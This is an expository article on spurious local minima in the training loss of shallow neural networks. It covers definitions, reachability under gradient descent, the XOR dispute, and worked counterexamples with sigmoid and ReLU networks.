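# Spurious local minima in the training loss of shallow neural networks

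## Training loss, local minima and what has to be proved

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it can stop at a point that no small change improves, even though a very different setting of the weights would give a lower loss. Theorists call such a point a spurious, "bad" or "sub-optimal" local minimum. They have studied these minima mostly in shallow networks, which have a single layer of neurons between input and output, because the loss of a shallow network is simple enough to write out and analyze by hand.

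Gradient descent trains real networks well even though their losses are not convex (bowl-shaped) and so can have poor local minima where any local search can get stuck. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, called this success one of the biggest mysteries of deep learning, and Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, still count it among the field's core mysteries.

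### The network and its loss

A shallow network with $k$ neurons takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c.$$

Neuron $j$ forms a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ (its bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation. The network sums the $k$ results with output weights $v_j$ and adds a constant $c$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all $k(d+2)+1$ adjustable numbers. Two activations recur in this literature: the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, and the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Some authors simplify the network further. Safran and Shamir, for example, fix every output weight at 1 and drop the constants, which leaves a plain sum of ReLUs.

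Given $m$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, the squared-error training loss (or empirical risk) is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

Many papers halve this sum or divide it by $m$. That rescales the loss values but leaves every minimum where it was.

The squared error is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights. Swapping two neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, so swapping them at a global minimum gives another global minimum. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between these two minima would also be a global minimum. But the two neurons are identical at the midpoint, and the network usually fits the data worse there. A non-convex loss can have spurious minima but doesn't have to. For example, linear networks, with $\sigma(z)=z$, have a non-convex loss but, under mild conditions, no spurious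 minima.

The smallest nonlinear case already has them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey, discuss a network with one neuron, no constants and one training example. With a ReLU and the example $x=1$, $y=1$, its loss is

$$L(v,w) = \big(1 - v\max(0,w)\big)^2.$$

Any positive $w$ with $vw=1$ gives zero loss. If $w$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss is 1 for every $v$.

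### Where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights $\theta_0$ and repeats

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\alpha>0$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss in each weight. Write $r_i = f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ for the error on example $i$ and $z_{ij} = w_j\cdot x_i + b_j$ for the number that enters neuron $j$'s activation. Then

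$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = 2\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(z_{ij}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = 2\sum_i r_i\, v_j\, \sigma'(z_{ij})\, x_i .$$

These are sums over examples, and their terms can cancel. A network may be badly wrong on many examples and still have zero gradient, because a change that helps some examples hurts others by the same amount. Every term can also be zero. If a ReLU neuron receives a negative number on every example, both $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are zero, and its weights never change again. Practitioners call this a dead neuron. In the one-neuron example, this happens whenever $w<0$.

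A point with zero gradient is a critical point, and gradient descent does not move from it. A critical point can be a saddle point rather than a minimum, in which case some small change lowers the loss. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that for a smooth loss and small enough steps, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given saddle with strictly negative curvature in some direction. Their example is the function $\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 y^2$, which has a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent converges to it only from points exactly on the $x$-axis, and a random start almost surely misses that line. If such saddles are ruled out, the points where gradient descent can settle are mostly local minima, so it matters how low the loss is there.

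Sun and colleagues locate the problem by splitting the final shortfall in two. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights at which training actually ends, $\theta^\infty$ the point it would approach if it ran forever, and $L^*$ the lowest possible loss. Then

$$L(\hat\theta)-L^* = \big[L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^\infty)\big] + \big[L(\theta^\infty)-L^*\big].$$

More computing time shrinks the difference in the left bracket, but it cannot remove the contribution of spurious minima to the right bracket.

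### Local, spurious, strict and flat minima

A setting $\hat\theta$ is a local minimum if, for some distance $\varepsilon>0$,

$$L(\hat\theta) \le L(\theta) \quad \text{whenever } \|\theta-\hat\theta\|<\varepsilon .$$

It is spurious if in addition

$$\inf_\theta L(\theta) < L(\hat\theta).$$

The formula has an infimum instead of a minimum because some losses keep falling as the weights grow without bound, and then no setting attains the lowest value. A local minimum is strict if its neighbors are all worse,

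$$L(\hat\theta) < L(\theta) \quad \text{whenever } 0<\|\theta-\hat\theta\|<\varepsilon ,$$

and flat if, however small $\varepsilon$ is, there is some

$$\theta\neq\hat\theta \quad \text{with } \|\theta-\hat\theta\|<\varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ L(\theta)=L(\hat\theta).$$

ReLU networks with trainable output weights have no strict local minima. Multiplying a neuron's $w_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive number and dividing $v_j$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum lies on a curve of parameter settings with the same loss. Fixing the output weights at 1, as Safran and Shamir do, rules out this rescaling and makes strict minima possible.

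The difference between strict and flat minima matters when the data change slightly. On a small enough sphere around a strict minimum, the loss is higher than at the center by some margin. A change in the data that shifts the loss by less than half that margin still leaves a local minimum inside the sphere. A flat minimum has no such margin, so a small change in the data may remove it. The proof in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) has to work around this problem, and does so using a one-neuron network that has a strict minimum.

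Some plateaus in the loss are more harmful than others. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) extends strictness from points to sets: a closed and bounded set $S$ of weights is a set-wise strict minimum if, for some $\varepsilon>0$, $L(\theta)<L(\theta')$ for every $\theta$ in $S$ and every $\theta'$ outside $S$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. A plateau surrounded by higher loss meets this definition, but one with a downhill edge does not, even if nearly all its points are local minima. The one-neuron ReLU loss has a plateau of the second kind: from $v=1$, $w=-1$, one can raise $w$ to zero without changing the loss, then keep raising it until the loss reaches zero. Gradient descent does not follow this path because the gradient on the plateau is zero.

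### Existence is not reachability

A spurious minimum affects training only if gradient descent converges to it, which depends on the initial weights and the step size as well as on the loss. Lee and colleagues define the stable set of a point $\theta^*$ as all the initial weights from which gradient descent converges to $\theta^*$. Whether a spurious minimum is reachable therefore depends on how likely the random initial weights are to fall in its stable set or, for a flat minimum, in the union of the stable sets of all points on the plateau.

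We can calculate exactly how often gradient descent fails on the one-neuron loss. Suppose $v$ and $w$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and gradient descent takes very small steps. Half of all starts have $w<0$, and these never move. Starts with both weights positive reach zero loss. If $w$ is positive and $v$ negative, each step raises $v$ and lowers $w$ while $w^2-v^2$ stays nearly constant, so whichever weight started closer to zero reaches it first. If that is $w$, the neuron dies; if it is $v$, the output weight turns positive and training succeeds. Training therefore fails from $1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8$ of all starts. This rate would be zero if both weights always started positive.

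Josz and Ouyang (2025) proved in *Reachability of gradient descent* that every local minimum of a smooth semi-algebraic loss (roughly, one that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe) is the limit of gradient descent from some starting point, provided the steps are small enough and do not shrink too fast. Runs that start close enough to the minimum also stay close. A version for non-smooth losses, with a small constant step, covers the losses of ReLU networks. These guarantees are weak because they only establish that a suitable starting point exists. The theorem for smooth losses also applies to saddle points, including those that gradient descent has no chance of reaching from a random start.

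Large steps can prevent gradient descent from converging to a minimum. Near a minimum, a step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$, so the iterates move away along that direction if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\alpha$.

Safran and Shamir said that their existence proof does not establish how likely training is to reach the minima, and they used experiments to study that. In the setting they studied, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated training from 10,000 random starts and found that many runs ended at a few distinct loss levels above zero, so training can get stuck at bad minima in that setting. Sun and colleagues describe how proofs and experiments like these changed what researchers hoped was true. Researchers first hypothesized that every local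 minimum is global. After counterexamples appeared, they adopted the weaker hypothesis that descent methods avoid the bad minima that exist.

The absence of spurious minima does not guarantee that training succeeds, either. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which compose multilinear maps along a tree, and proved that for targets the model can represent, every local minimum of smallest norm is global. These models can represent parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, but gradient descent cannot learn parity functions in a polynomial number of steps. Furman and colleagues suggest that extremely flat saddle points explain this failure.

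### The two parts of a proof

To prove that $\hat\theta$ is a spurious local minimum, one must show that no small perturbation of the weights lowers the loss and that some other choice of weights has a lower loss.

Showing that a distant setting of the weights has lower loss is usually the easier part, since one example is enough. That setting need not be the best one, or even a critical point. In one proof in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016), it is a point where training would still be pushing the weights toward infinity.

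To prove that a point is a local minimum, one must show that no sufficiently small perturbation lowers the loss. A zero gradient is not enough, because saddles have one too. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is also positive, the point is a strict local minimum. But this never holds for ReLU networks with trainable output weights, because the curvature is zero along the curve of equally good settings. Lee and colleagues point out that for functions with very degenerate Hessians, even deciding whether a given point is a local minimum can be computationally intractable in the worst case. Theorists therefore pick points with special structure. In *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) place a ReLU network where small perturbations switch no neuron on or off for any example, so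 that all nearby networks are linear on the data and none can beat the least-squares fit. For smooth activations, they expand the loss in powers of the perturbation (a Taylor expansion) and show that the terms that determine the sign of the change in loss cannot be negative. Safran and Shamir use a computer to find a point with almost zero gradient and to bound the derivatives around it tightly enough to guarantee an exact local minimum within a known tiny distance.

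In the one-neuron example, the point $v=1$, $w=-1$ is a local minimum because any change smaller than 1 keeps $w$ negative, so the output stays at zero and the loss at 1. It is spurious because the loss is zero at $v=1$, $w=1$.

### Assumptions about data and width

Data are realizable if some parameter setting $\theta^*$ fits them exactly, so that $f_{\theta^*}(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$. Theorists often guarantee this by generating the outputs with a fixed network, the teacher, and training another network, the student, to reproduce them. Realizability makes the comparison part of the proof immediate, because the lowest loss is zero and any local minimum with positive loss is spurious. Yun and colleagues object to the assumption because real data rarely come from a small network.

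In place of a finite dataset, many papers study the population loss, the expected error over the whole distribution of inputs:

$$L_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta^*}(x))^2\big].$$

Safran and Shamir, like Huang and colleagues, draw the inputs from a standard Gaussian, which lets them write this expectation in closed form. Results about the population loss do not automatically carry over to the training loss, or the reverse. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, observe that the population loss is generally much better behaved, and that sampling a finite dataset can create many spurious minima. These minima can be shallow. If the training loss stays within $\nu$ of the population loss everywhere, leaving a dip that exists only in the training loss takes a climb of at most $2\nu$. The two losses can also differ in whether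 a neuron can be dead. A finite dataset can lie entirely on a neuron's inactive side, whereas under Gaussian inputs a ReLU neuron without a bias is active half the time for any nonzero weights.

The word "overparameterized" has two meanings here. In teacher–student work, it means that the student has more neurons than the teacher, as when Huang and colleagues use a student with 18 neurons and a teacher with 17. Elsewhere, it means that the network is large compared with the number of training examples. Li and colleagues call a network wide when its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, while practitioners more often count parameters. These two measures can differ by a lot. A shallow network with 10 inputs and 50 neurons has 601 parameters, so on 500 examples it has more parameters than data but only a tenth of the neurons that Li and colleagues' condition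 requires. For a population loss, only the comparison with the teacher makes sense, since the number of examples is effectively infinite.

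## A single sigmoid neuron and the XOR problem

The one-neuron ReLU network has a bad plateau because a ReLU is flat for negative inputs. A sigmoid levels off at both ends, which lets a single neuron have many spurious minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied a neuron that returns $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, with no output weight or bias, trained to minimize squared error. They proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

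Their construction relies on saturation. When $w\cdot x$ is far from zero, the neuron's output on that example is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes with the weights. The example then adds a nearly constant amount to the loss, so it has almost no effect on where the minima are.

### Two examples, two minima

Auer and colleagues plot the loss for one weight and two examples: input 10 with desired output 0.55, and input 0.7 with desired output 0.25. The loss is

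$$L(w) = \big(\sigma(10w)-0.55\big)^2 + \big(\sigma(0.7w)-0.25\big)^2 .$$

A pocket calculator is enough to trace its shape:

| $w$ | $\sigma(10w)$ | $\sigma(0.7w)$ | $L(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.3396 |
| −1.57 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.3025 |
| −0.53 | 0.005 | 0.408 | 0.3221 |
| 0.013 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.0640 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.3773 |

The loss has two local minima, near $w=-1.57$ and $w=0.013$, with a low hump between them. At $w=-1.57$ the neuron fits the example with input 0.7 exactly. It is saturated on the example with input 10, whose loss stays at $0.55^2=0.3025$ when $w$ changes slightly. Near zero, $\sigma(10w)$ changes quickly with $w$ while the loss on the small input hardly varies, so the minimum lies close to the weight that fits the large input. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $w=-1.57$ from any start below about $-0.53$, and the loss there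 is nearly five times the loss at the other minimum.

### From two minima to exponentially many

The general proof adds examples one at a time. Suppose a dataset already gives some number of local minima, all at positive $w$. The next example has a huge input $X$ and desired output $\sigma(w^*)$ for some positive $w^*$. Its loss is zero at the tiny weight $w=w^*/X$ and higher on either side. The old loss is almost constant over the short interval around this point, so the total loss has a new local minimum there. At the old minima the new example is saturated and adds a constant, so they all remain. Repeating this step from a single example gives $n$ examples with $n$ local minima. The $n$ examples can even share the same desired output.

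The argument depends little on the sigmoid itself. Auer and colleagues require that the activation is not constant, that the loss is zero only when the output is exactly right, and that the loss composed with the activation is a continuous and bounded function of $w\cdot x$. Squared error with a sigmoid or with tanh (a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1) meets these conditions. Squared error with a ReLU does not, because it is unbounded. The proof uses arbitrarily large inputs, but the table shows that moderate ones can be enough.

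To get exponential growth, take $d$ weights and divide the $n$ examples evenly among the $d$ coordinate axes, so that every input has only one nonzero entry. Each example then depends on a single weight, and the loss separates:

$$L(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} E(w_j),$$

where $E$ is the one-weight loss with $\lfloor n/d\rfloor$ local minima. Any combination of one-weight minima, one per coordinate, is a local minimum of the sum, which gives

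$$\lfloor n/d\rfloor^{d}$$

of them. Ten examples in two dimensions give 25 minima, and 100 examples in 20 dimensions give $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion. If the neuron also has a trainable bias, the count falls to $\lfloor n/2d\rfloor^{d}$, and the proof additionally requires some smoothness and a symmetry that squared error has with both the sigmoid and tanh.

Nearly all of these minima can be bad. If the two examples from the table are placed on each of 20 axes, the resulting 40 examples produce $2^{20}$ local minima, about a million, and exactly one is global. Because the loss separates into one term per weight, each weight descends independently of the others. A weight drawn from a standard normal distribution starts on the good side of the hump about 70% of the time, so all 20 do so less than once in a thousand runs. Safran and Shamir note that, for such constructions, the chance of starting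 in the basin of a bad minimum is exponentially high in the dimension.

These datasets are very artificial, and Auer and colleagues left open whether any natural data produce exponentially many minima. Spurious minima also require data that no weights fit exactly. If some weights $w_0$ fit every example exactly, then along the straight line from any other weights $w_1$ to $w_0$, each $w\cdot x_i$ moves steadily toward its correct value. Since the sigmoid is increasing, so does each output. No example's loss rises, so $w_1$ cannot be a spurious minimum.

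### The matching loss

Squared error is convex for a linear neuron, so it does not create these minima alone. The sigmoid does not either. Auer and colleagues define, for any increasing differentiable activation, a matching loss

$$\ell(y,\hat y) = \int_{\sigma^{-1}(y)}^{\sigma^{-1}(\hat y)} \big(\sigma(z)-y\big)\,dz .$$

Write $a=w\cdot x$ for the number that enters the activation. The derivative of the matching loss with respect to $a$ is simply $\sigma(a)-y$, and the second derivative is $\sigma'(a)$, which is never negative. Over a whole dataset the Hessian is

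$$\sum_i \sigma'(w\cdot x_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top},$$

which has no negative eigenvalues for any $w$. The loss is therefore convex, even when no weights fit the data. For a linear neuron the matching loss is squared error, up to a factor of one half. For the sigmoid it is the entropic loss

$$y\ln\frac{y}{\hat y} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\hat y},$$

which differs from the familiar cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the weights.

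The gradient of squared error is $2(\sigma(a)-y)\,\sigma'(a)\,x$. The extra factor $\sigma'(a)$ goes to zero when the neuron saturates, so a neuron that is confidently wrong gets almost no correction. The matching loss has no such factor. In the two-example problem, its slope at $w=-1.57$ is

$$10\,(0-0.55) + 0.7\,(0.25-0.25) = -5.5,$$

which pushes $w$ firmly upward, and its only minimum is near $w=0.013$. So the bad minima come from pairing a saturating activation with a loss that does not match it. The remedy covers one neuron only. With a hidden layer, the argument about swapping two neurons applies to the matching loss too, and the loss is no longer convex in the weights.

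### Spurious minima with binary data

*Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) refuted the common belief, based on an analogy with linear least squares, that a network without hidden neurons could have no spurious minima. Earlier counterexamples had needed real-valued inputs, but this one uses binary inputs and outputs, which practitioners often used. It has a tanh neuron and 125 examples, each with five inputs of $+1$ or $-1$. One of the inputs can serve as a constant, which leaves four weights and a threshold.

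Every example has desired output 1. The construction starts from five linearly independent input vectors, each with three entries of $+1$ and two of $-1$. Each occurs 15 times, and its negative occurs once. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, the neuron cannot output 1 on both a vector and its negative. If it outputs $t$ on the vector, the 16 examples cost

$$15(1-t)^2 + (1+t)^2,$$

which is smallest at $t=0.875$. Because the five vectors are independent, exactly one weight setting achieves this compromise on all of them at once: every weight equals $\tfrac12\ln 15\approx 1.354$. The loss there is 18.75, and the minimum is strict.

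The last step of the proof adds 45 copies of the input whose five entries are all $-1$, again with desired output 1. At the weights just described, this input gives $w\cdot x\approx -6.8$, so the neuron outputs almost exactly $-1$ and each copy adds about 4 to the loss. The total loss is about 198.75. If all weights are zero, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere and each of the 125 examples adds 1, so the loss is only 125. Therefore, if there is still a local minimum near the original point after the 45 copies are added, it is spurious.

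The spurious minimum survives because the neuron is saturated on the new examples, so they add little slope to the loss. Sontag and Sussmann prove a lemma that makes this precise. Let $f$ have zero gradient at the center of a ball of radius $r$ and curvature at least $C$ in every direction throughout the ball, and let $g$ have slope at most $A$ there. If $Cr>2A$, then $f+g$ has a local minimum inside the ball. Moving from the center to the edge raises $f$ by at least $Cr^2/2$ and lowers $g$ by at most $Ar$, so $f+g$ is higher at the edge than at the center. Here the loss on the new examples has slope about 0.002 and the loss on the original examples has curvature about 0.7 or more, so the minimum shifts only slightly. The spurious minimum is stable in the same way when the desired outputs are moved slightly inside the interval from −1 to 1. Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether much smaller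 binary examples exist.

A loss that does not penalize an output for overshooting its target also helps, though less completely than the matching loss does. Sontag and Sussmann (1991), in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, showed that if some weights separate the two classes, gradient flow on this loss finds separating weights in finite time from any start. Bad local minima can remain if no weights separate the classes.

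### The XOR dispute

None of these networks has a hidden layer. The natural test case for networks that do was the exclusive-or function, XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single neuron cannot compute it, since no straight line separates $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The usual small network for the task has two hidden sigmoid neurons feeding a sigmoid output neuron, with nine weights including the biases. Although the problem is small, researchers disagreed for more than a decade about whether this network's loss has spurious minima.

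Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations*, trained XOR networks hundreds of times and reported two failures, both at the same place in the version with two hidden neurons. The network answered $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ correctly but returned 0.5 on $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. They stopped after 6,587 presentations of each point because further training only made the weights larger, and they called this place a local minimum. They reported that the network escaped it with a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, announced a proof that a manifold of local minima with nonzero error exists. In 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis published what they presented as a complete solution, with four kinds of true local minima and five sample weight settings.

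In all four kinds, the network gives the same output for two, three or all four of the points, and that output is the average of their desired outputs. The 0.5 in the failed runs is the average of 0 and 1. A network that gives two points the same output can do no better than the average, which is why these settings look like minima.

Later proofs contradicted reports of local minima in the XOR loss. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, examined the paths through weight space along which training might leave a supposed minimum, and proved that the loss has none. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, found regions of local minima, but only where at least one hidden neuron is saturated on two or more of the four points. From every finite weight setting, a path of strictly decreasing loss leads to zero error. Fukumizu and Amari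 (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, explain that what earlier authors had taken for local minima correspond to minima with infinite parameter values.

The failed runs of 1985 show how a minimum can exist only at infinity. In those runs, turning on the second input switched on both hidden neurons. Both hidden outputs were close to 1 for $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the output neuron received nearly the same signal for the two points. With finite weights the two signals still differ slightly, and a coordinated change of several weights can widen the gap and lower the loss. As the weights grow, the gap shrinks toward zero but closes only in the limit.

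Computer arithmetic can turn this limit into a real obstacle. $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. Above these thresholds the computed gap is exactly zero, as it would be with infinite weights. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers use their result to explain why experiments with higher numerical precision found fewer "local minima".

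Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, checked the claimed minima numerically. Gradient descent did stall from each of Lisboa and Perantonis's five settings. In one case the loss was still just above 0.5 after 10,000 iterations and had changed little after 100,000. But a search program found a descending path from all five to a solution. Bland then tried 2,744 starting points, one for each combination of Boolean functions that the three neurons can compute. From about 85% of them, gradient descent failed to solve XOR within a practical number of iterations, but the program again found a descending path out of every stopping point. These searches used small finite steps, so they are weaker evidence than a proof, but their results agree with the proofs. Rumelhart and colleagues had only two failures in hundreds of runs, largely because they started from small random weights, whereas Bland's starting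 points cover the weight space much more widely and include many plateaus.

Bland explains why gradient descent misses the path to a solution. On the plateaus, the direction of steepest descent slopes very gently toward larger weights, and following it reduces the loss less and less. The path to a solution starts out almost parallel to the contours of the loss and is often curved. Bland also objects to authors who call any point a local minimum if training does not leave it within some number of iterations, since that depends on the step size and how long the experimenter waits. Fukumizu and Amari similarly observe that learning curves often stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly, so anyone who stops during the level stretch will easily mistake it for a minimum.

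Saddles caused a different mistake. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that the points in Blum's manifold are saddles, as are the settings of Lisboa and Perantonis with both output weights zero. They also analyzed an even smaller XOR network, with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*. Its output is

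$$\sigma\big(u_0+u_1x_1+u_2x_2+v\,\sigma(w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2)\big),$$

the desired outputs are 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. At $u_0=-0.5$, $v=1$ and all other weights zero, the network outputs 0.5 on every point and the loss is 0.32. Changing any one of the seven weights raises the loss, so seven separate plots, one per weight, all show a minimum. But set $w_1=w_2=1$ and $u_1=u_2=-\tfrac14$ together, and the loss falls to about 0.312. Smaller changes in the same proportion lower it too: with $w_1=w_2=t$ and $u_1=u_2=-t/4$, the drop is about $t^3/80$ for small positive $t$. It is so slight that a numerical test could easily miss it.

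*The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves that every critical point of this smaller network with nonzero error is a saddle. Because the saddles fill no volume in weight space, it concludes that training reaches zero error with probability one. Gradient descent on the full loss made no progress when started exactly at the saddle where all weights are zero. Updating the weights after each example instead let training escape, because the gradients of the individual examples are nonzero there even though they sum to zero.

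The network with two hidden neurons has no finite minima on the four XOR points, but this need not hold for other networks or data. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) showed that the network with three hidden neurons has a region of local minima with nonzero error. This contradicted an accepted theorem that $t-1$ hidden neurons rule out such minima on $t$ points, and they traced the theorem's failure to an unusual definition of "local minimum". Świrszcz and colleagues later built a ten-point dataset on which a sigmoid network has a bad local minimum.

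Adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, as practitioners often do, also changes the answer. The penalty grows without bound as the weights do, so training can no longer drift toward infinity and must settle at finite weights. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, added such a penalty to an XOR network with two hidden tanh neurons and searched for critical points with four algorithms. They found 61 that are distinct up to swapping neurons and flipping signs, 17 of them minima. Counting the symmetric copies gives their estimate of 488 critical points, 136 of them minima. Only 4 of the 17 distinct minima classify all four points correctly, and the other 13 get just two right. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found fewer minima as they strengthened the penalty.

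## Hand-built datasets of five to ten points

The XOR network with two hidden neurons has no spurious minimum at finite weights, but other tiny datasets do produce one, and for ReLU networks this can be checked by hand. Świrszcz and colleagues built several such datasets to test a popular explanation from statistical physics of why training works. It treats the loss of a large network as a random function of many variables, and the local minima of such functions tend to be close in value to the global minimum. They objected that the theory rests on assumptions that real models do not meet, and that a finite network can learn arbitrarily badly on a finite dataset.

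### One neuron and five points

Their smallest example has five training examples with one input each, and a network with one ReLU neuron whose four numbers are all trainable:

$$f(x) = v\max(0,\,wx+b) + c.$$

The graph of this function is flat on one side of a kink at $x=-b/w$ and slopes in a straight line on the other. The table compares two settings of the weights.

| $x$ | desired output | output at $w=1,\ b=-3,\ v=1,\ c=0$ | output at $w=-7,\ b=-4,\ v=1,\ c=0$ |
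|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Loss** | | **18** | **14** |

With $w=1$, the network fits the three points on the right exactly and misses each of the two on the left by 3, so the loss is $9+9=18$. With $w=-7$, it fits the leftmost point and misses three others by 3, 1 and 2, so the loss is $9+1+4=14$. Therefore $w=1$ is not a global minimum.

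To show that it is a local minimum, Świrszcz and colleagues change all four numbers at once by small amounts. The neuron's input is 2 at $x=5$, 1 at $x=4$, −2 at $x=1$ and −4 at $x=-1$, and small changes cannot flip any of these signs. At $x=3$ the input is exactly 0, so even the smallest change can switch the neuron on or off, and the proof has to treat both cases.

The trick is to describe the change by its effect on the sloping part of the graph. Let $w$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ now stand for the changed numbers, and define

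$$p = vw-1, \qquad q = vb+3 .$$

The output is $vwx+vb+c = (x-3)+(px+q+c)$ wherever the neuron is active and $c$ wherever it is inactive. The desired output at 3, 4 and 5 is $x-3$, so the error is $px+q+c$ at any of these points where the neuron is active.

If the neuron is on at $x=3$, the loss is

$$(3p+q+c)^2+(4p+q+c)^2+(5p+q+c)^2+(c+3)^2+(c-3)^2 .$$

The last two terms add up to $2c^2+18$, because the two desired outputs on the flat part, −3 and 3, average to the current constant, zero. If the neuron is off at $x=3$, the error there is $c$, and the loss is

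$$(4p+q+c)^2+(5p+q+c)^2+3c^2+18 .$$

Both expressions are 18 plus a sum of squares, so no small change brings the loss below 18. The loss is quadratic in $p$, $q$ and $c$, whereas in the original four numbers it is a polynomial of degree four, which would be awkward to bound from below.

The loss stays at 18 only if $p=q=c=0$, which means $vw=1$ and $vb=-3$. Rescaling the ReLU neuron traces out the curve of these settings, so the minimum is flat along this curve. The neuron switches at $x=3$, but this creates no corner in the loss here because the error on that example is zero.

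The shape of the graph gives a shorter proof and shows how bad the minimum is. If $vw>0$, the graph of a one-neuron network never falls, so its outputs $a$ at $x=-1$ and $b'$ at $x=1$ satisfy $a\le b'$, which makes $(a-3)^2+(b'+3)^2$ at least 18. No network with $vw>0$ therefore has a loss below 18, however far its weights are from those in the table. If $vw<0$, the graph never rises. The desired outputs at the last four points rise, so the best such graph is flat across them at their average, zero, and its loss is 14. The lowest loss this network can reach is therefore 14.

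A continuous path between the two settings must pass through $vw=0$, where the output is the same for every input. The best constant output is the mean desired output, 0.6, which gives a loss of 21.2. The loss on any path from the bad minimum to the global one therefore has to rise from 18 to at least 21.2. This means the bad minimum lies in a spurious valley, a region from which no path reaches the global minimum without the loss rising.

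### Neurons on the wrong part of the data

One neuron cannot fit those five points at all, which makes a poor outcome less surprising. In the next example, two neurons can fit the data exactly and still have a spurious minimum. The six examples fall into two groups:

$$(-1,5),\ (0,0),\ (1,-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (10,-3),\ (11,-4),\ (12,-5).$$

The right-hand group lies on a straight line and the left-hand group does not. The network is $f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x+b_1)+v_2\max(0,w_2x+b_2)+c$, with these two settings:

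| | $w_1$ | $b_1$ | $v_1$ | $w_2$ | $b_2$ | $v_2$ | $c$ | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Spurious minimum | −3 | 13/3 | 1 | 1 | −10 | −1 | −3 | 8/3 |

The proposition gives $w_2 = -1$ in both settings, but substitution shows that it must be $+1$. With that value, the first setting reproduces all six desired outputs. The second reproduces the three on the right but gives 13/3, 4/3 and −5/3 on the left, so its errors there are −2/3, 4/3 and −2/3. The squared errors add up to 8/3.

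The second setting is a local minimum. There, the three left-hand examples activate only the first neuron, and small changes to the weights do not alter that, so the output on those examples is a straight line in $x$ for every nearby setting. The least-squares line through them is $-3x+\tfrac43$, with squared error 8/3, and the network already produces this line. The squared errors on the right-hand examples cannot be negative, so no nearby setting has a loss below 8/3.

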